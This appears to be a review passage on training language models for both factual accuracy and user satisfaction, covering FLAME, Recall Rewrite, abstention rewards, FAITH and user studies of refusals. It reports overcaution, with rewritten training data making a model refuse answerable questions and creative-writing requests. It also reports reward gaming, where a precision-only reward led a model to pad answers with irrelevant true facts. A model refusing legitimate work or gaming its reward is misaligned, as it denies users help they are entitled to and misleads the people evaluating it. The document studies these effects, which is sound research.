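Voting rules are another subject where recent, local information matters. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, researchers tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews, on real voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. NPR reported these figures, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

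The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. NPR found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Yet Claude had led YouGov's satisfaction surveys. Voting questions are a tiny part of what people ask, so Claude's users may have had good reasons to be satisfied overall, but their satisfaction did not show whether it would give them the right registration deadline.

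## Training for correct answers and satisfied users together

A developer who wants both correct answers and satisfied users has to train for both. Researchers have tried giving factual accuracy its own training data, its own reward, or both. These methods make answers more accurate, but the trained models often give fewer answers. It is less certain that users would be as satisfied, because models did nearly all the judging.

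### FLAME: separate training for factual requests

Training a model on more accurate responses can make its own responses less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model write biographies with and without retrieved documents. Sources supported 55.4% of its claims when it had the documents and 39.1% when it did not. When writing from memory, a model tuned on the aided biographies scored 35.7%, while one tuned on the unaided biographies scored 37.9%. Preference training that favored the aided biographies over the unaided ones lowered the score to 23.5%. The likely reason is that the aided biographies contained facts the model did not know.

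For the main experiment, Lin and colleagues tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 instructions with human-written responses. They then gave it preference training, using the tuned model to judge its own responses. In AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the resulting model beat the version without preference training 72.9% of the time. Its answers were 64% longer, and its biographies averaged 35.0 errors, up from 26.8.

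FLAME first has the tuned model sort instructions into those that call for facts and those that don't. For factual ones, the SFT data uses the base model's own responses instead of human ones. Preference training then adds pairs of responses that differ in how many of their claims a fact-checking system could support. The table compares the versions, with win rates measured against ordinary preference training.

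| Training | Win rate | Claims supported in biographies | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 27.1 | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary preferences | 50.0 | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factual preferences only | 40.8 | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Both kinds of preference | 51.7 | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME (both, after factual SFT) | 51.2 | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

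Training on factual preferences alone produced more appealing answers than SFT but less appealing ones than ordinary preference training. FLAME improved on SFT in both appeal and accuracy, and it matched ordinary preference training on appeal while making fewer errors. Its biographies still contained slightly more errors than those from SFT alone, because they contained more claims overall. When the researchers drew factual preference pairs from all requests without sorting them by kind, the win rate of the version trained on both kinds of preference fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

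### Training on single facts

A gain on one kind of factual task may not carry over to another. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO to prefer the more accurate of two biographies. The model's biography score rose from 86.4% to 91.9%, but its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 56.0% on questions with a false premise and from 74.3% to 70.2% on short factual questions.

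Yuan and colleagues suspected that comparing whole biographies doesn't show a model which fact was wrong. They broke the biographies into single statements and repeatedly asked the model whether each was true. When its answers to the same statement conflicted, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one as an "atomic" preference. Adding 2,063 such pairs raised accuracy to 67.3% on false premises and 77.3% on short questions, but lowered it slightly on biographies.

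The average over all four tests was then 76.2%, up from 72.6% with biographies alone but still below the 78.2% the model had scored before any of this training. Some other preference algorithms did better, and one reached 81.9%. All of these scores came from automatic evaluation, and the experiments did not measure whether the answers became more or less appealing.

### Removing claims the base model does not know

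FLAME's factual SFT data assumes that a base model's own responses contain only things it knows. Becker and colleagues instead kept the human-written responses and checked them claim by claim. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini splits a response into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
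3. It compares those answers with the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.
4. It rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains to answer the request, the new response is a refusal.

Suppose a response states that Jupiter has the shortest day and gives the year a certain probe reached it. If the base model answers "Jupiter" to four of the five questions, the first claim is kept. If it gets the year right for only one question, the second claim is removed.

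Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 responses from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and classified 79.4% of the claims that needed knowledge as known. They tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on either the original or the rewritten responses, then asked each version to write about each of 500 people and 500 varied real-world subjects.

| Result | Biographies, original data | Biographies, rewritten data | Varied subjects, original data | Varied subjects, rewritten data |
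|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 | 2 | 55 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| FActScore | 34.1 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 84.1 |

The biography FActScore more than doubled, but much of that increase comes from the scoring rule, which counts a refusal as fully supported. The 252 refusals contribute 100 points each, so the average for the 248 biographies the model actually wrote is

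$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52.4$$

The same calculation for the original data gives 33.6, so the gain among answered requests is about 19 points instead of 42. Even 19 points probably overstates the improvement in the model's writing. Almost all the refusals were about people for whom the other version had produced unsupported claims, so the 248 answered requests were about easier subjects.

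The table implies that refusing cut the number of unsupported biography claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but also removed 2,500 supported ones. On the varied subjects, where the model was more accurate, refusing removed about 1,900 supported claims and only 1,300 unsupported ones. A user who minds a false claim as much as they value a true one would therefore be better off with the refusals on biographies, but worse off with them on the varied subjects.

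### Refusing the wrong questions

The rewritten data also made the model refuse more questions that have answers. One test mixes real search questions with an equal number of versions that contain invented concepts. The model went from refusing 51% of the unanswerable questions to refusing 79%, but its refusals of answerable ones also rose, from about 24% to 47%. Some of these refusals may have been sensible, since an answerable question can still be too hard for a model this small. Other refusals plainly were not, such as those on a test of instruction following, where the model refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for creative writing.

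This caution doesn't come from examples of refusals alone. Becker and colleagues compared training on known and unknown claims, with 302 refusals in every training set. The model refused to write 214 biographies after training on known claims and only 4 after training on unknown ones. It seems to learn when to refuse from the contrast between refusals and answers it could have given itself.

FLAME's SFT method scored 33.4 on biographies in this study, no better than ordinary SFT. The base model's responses contained false claims, and tuning on those responses may have reinforced the errors. The model was much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model Lin and colleagues used, and the comparison did not include FLAME's preference training.

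Released models can refuse requests for biographies of obscure people about as often. Olmo 3 7B refused 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after preference training and 229 after the final reinforcement learning. Becker and colleagues had models check the claims and collected no ratings of the responses, so their results don't show whether people would prefer the 252 refusals to biographies full of errors.

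### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to decline to answer if the reward penalizes errors in the way Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each size of penalty. The penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers, but a trained model may misjudge how likely it is to be right.

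Papers differ on how much training models to abstain lowers their performance. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. According to *KARL* (2026), existing methods that explicitly train models to abstain make them refuse too often and reduce overall accuracy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for declining that is higher on questions the agent is less likely to get right and lower when the agent declines too often.

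Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, describe the model's knowledge to it in words. They have the model answer each training question six times. If any answer is right, they label the model as having the knowledge. If all six answers mean the same thing, they label it "honest", even if all six are wrong. During training and use, the label goes into the prompt with the question. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and adds or subtracts up to 2 points depending on the label. Finally, a second model revises the answer using three Wikipedia passages.

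On three sets of short questions, Llama 3 8B trained with FAITH correctly answered an average of 74.3% of the questions it was judged to know, compared with 61.5% after ordinary SFT. A broader measure, which also gives credit for declining unknown questions, rose from 38.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from the labels, since SFT with labels alone reached 72.3% and 44.5% on the two measures.

The published reward formula may explain why reinforcement learning added little. The bonus depends only on the question's label, so it is the same for every answer to a given question. A refusal also gets no reward for correctness, so declining never gets a higher reward than guessing, even on a question the model cannot answer.

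FAITH also takes more computation per answer, because one model predicts the label, another answers and a third revises. Revisions that changed whether an answer was right usually corrected it (87% of the time on TriviaQA), but on a set of science questions they did not help more often than they hurt. Dong and colleagues scored everything against answer keys, so their results don't measure how people would receive the answers.

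### Long answers that stay on the subject

Methods for short questions don't determine what to reward in a long answer, where judges can prefer answers that are much less accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared QwQ 32B, a model that reasons before answering, with Qwen 2.5 32B, which does not. Sources supported 38.3% of the reasoning model's claims and 51.4% of Qwen 2.5's, yet GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the reasoning model's answers 68.0% of the time.

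The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a reward that can combine three qualities, using the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number of those claims that web sources support, so the first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. The table shows averages over six tests. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the original model.

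| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7 |

When the reward left out relevance, the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said that Wildes was an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward raised the win rate by almost 11 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

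Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked these results, partly because human fact-checking costs an estimated $4 per response. They used different models as judges in training and testing, so the answers are less likely to have merely suited one judge, but both judges could still share a bias. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly rewards both truthful claims and coverage of facts the base model knows, and also uses a model to judge overall quality.

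### What people think of refusals

Becker and colleagues' method often replaces a false answer with a refusal, and people may like the refusal less. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 599 people in the US each rated 18 answers to TruthfulQA questions. Some answers were true and some false, and four of the five groups also saw two or four refusals. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

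The group that saw no refusals rated its satisfaction with an equal mix of true and false answers at 3.38 out of 5 on average. True answers scored about 0.75 higher than false ones, which implies ratings of roughly 3.8 and 3.0. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2. On these figures, replacing a false answer with a refusal lowers the rating by about 1.8 points, while replacing it with a true answer raises it by only 0.75. To keep its average rating, a model would have to correct more than two false answers for each one it replaced with a refusal.

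Brief explanations, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 in sessions with two refusals. In sessions with four, the increase was small and not statistically significant.

Refusals did less damage to people's opinion of the system as a whole. Ratings of qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who strongly disliked uncertainty gave lower ratings to systems that refused. Refusals also didn't lead participants to consider the systems' other answers more accurate.

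The setting may have made refusals seem worse than they would in practice. Participants had no stake in the answers, so false ones did not harm them. Nahar and colleagues also rotated which questions the system refused, so it sometimes refused easy ones, whereas a well-trained model would mostly refuse hard ones.

Records of real conversations show that some users leave after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared nearly identical requests that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The estimates were precise enough for thirteen pairings of a model with a set of conversations. In seven of these, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

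Those requests all showed some sign of risky content, so most of the refusals were probably about safety, not missing knowledge. Another message from the user isn't always a good sign either. In one case, Kireyev attributes an apparent increase to persistent users who retried the refused request. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of safety refusals, the style of the response affected people's ethical judgments of it far more than the user's intent did.

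### Is the conflict unavoidable?

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that eliminating hallucinations completely faces fundamental obstacles because models have a "discrimination gap", meaning they cannot perfectly tell their correct answers from their errors. If so, making a model more cautious will also suppress some correct answers. Becker and colleagues' refusal test fits this view, since refusals of answerable questions rose almost as much as refusals of unanswerable ones. Most everyday questions have answers, so users could see more unwanted refusals than useful ones.

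Other results suggest that poor data and scoring cause much of the conflict. When Chen and colleagues changed only the reward, the win rate rose from well below 50% to above 50%, while precision stayed almost the same. FLAME made answers more accurate without making them less appealing to the judge. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation protected recall without lowering the judge's preference, although training only the attention layers seemed to lower it slightly.

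Both views can be right because they apply to different questions. If a model has learned the answer, better data and rewards can make its response both accurate and appealing, at least according to a model judge's ratings. No reward can supply a fact the model hasn't learned, so it has to look the fact up, guess or answer "I don't know." How often users encounter this depends on how much the model has learned and whether it can search.

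A model can also give its best answer and say how sure it is, as *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* recommends. This avoids the bare refusals that people dislike, but it works only if people correctly interpret how sure the model says it is. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites evidence that openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." change how much people trust and rely on an answer, and that the effect depends heavily on the exact wording.

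More detailed displays of a model's uncertainty don't necessarily help users. In a large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more often when the display marked uncertainty token by token. Marking uncertainty for each relation between items in the answer made them less likely to click links or search the web, and an uncertainty rating for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers.
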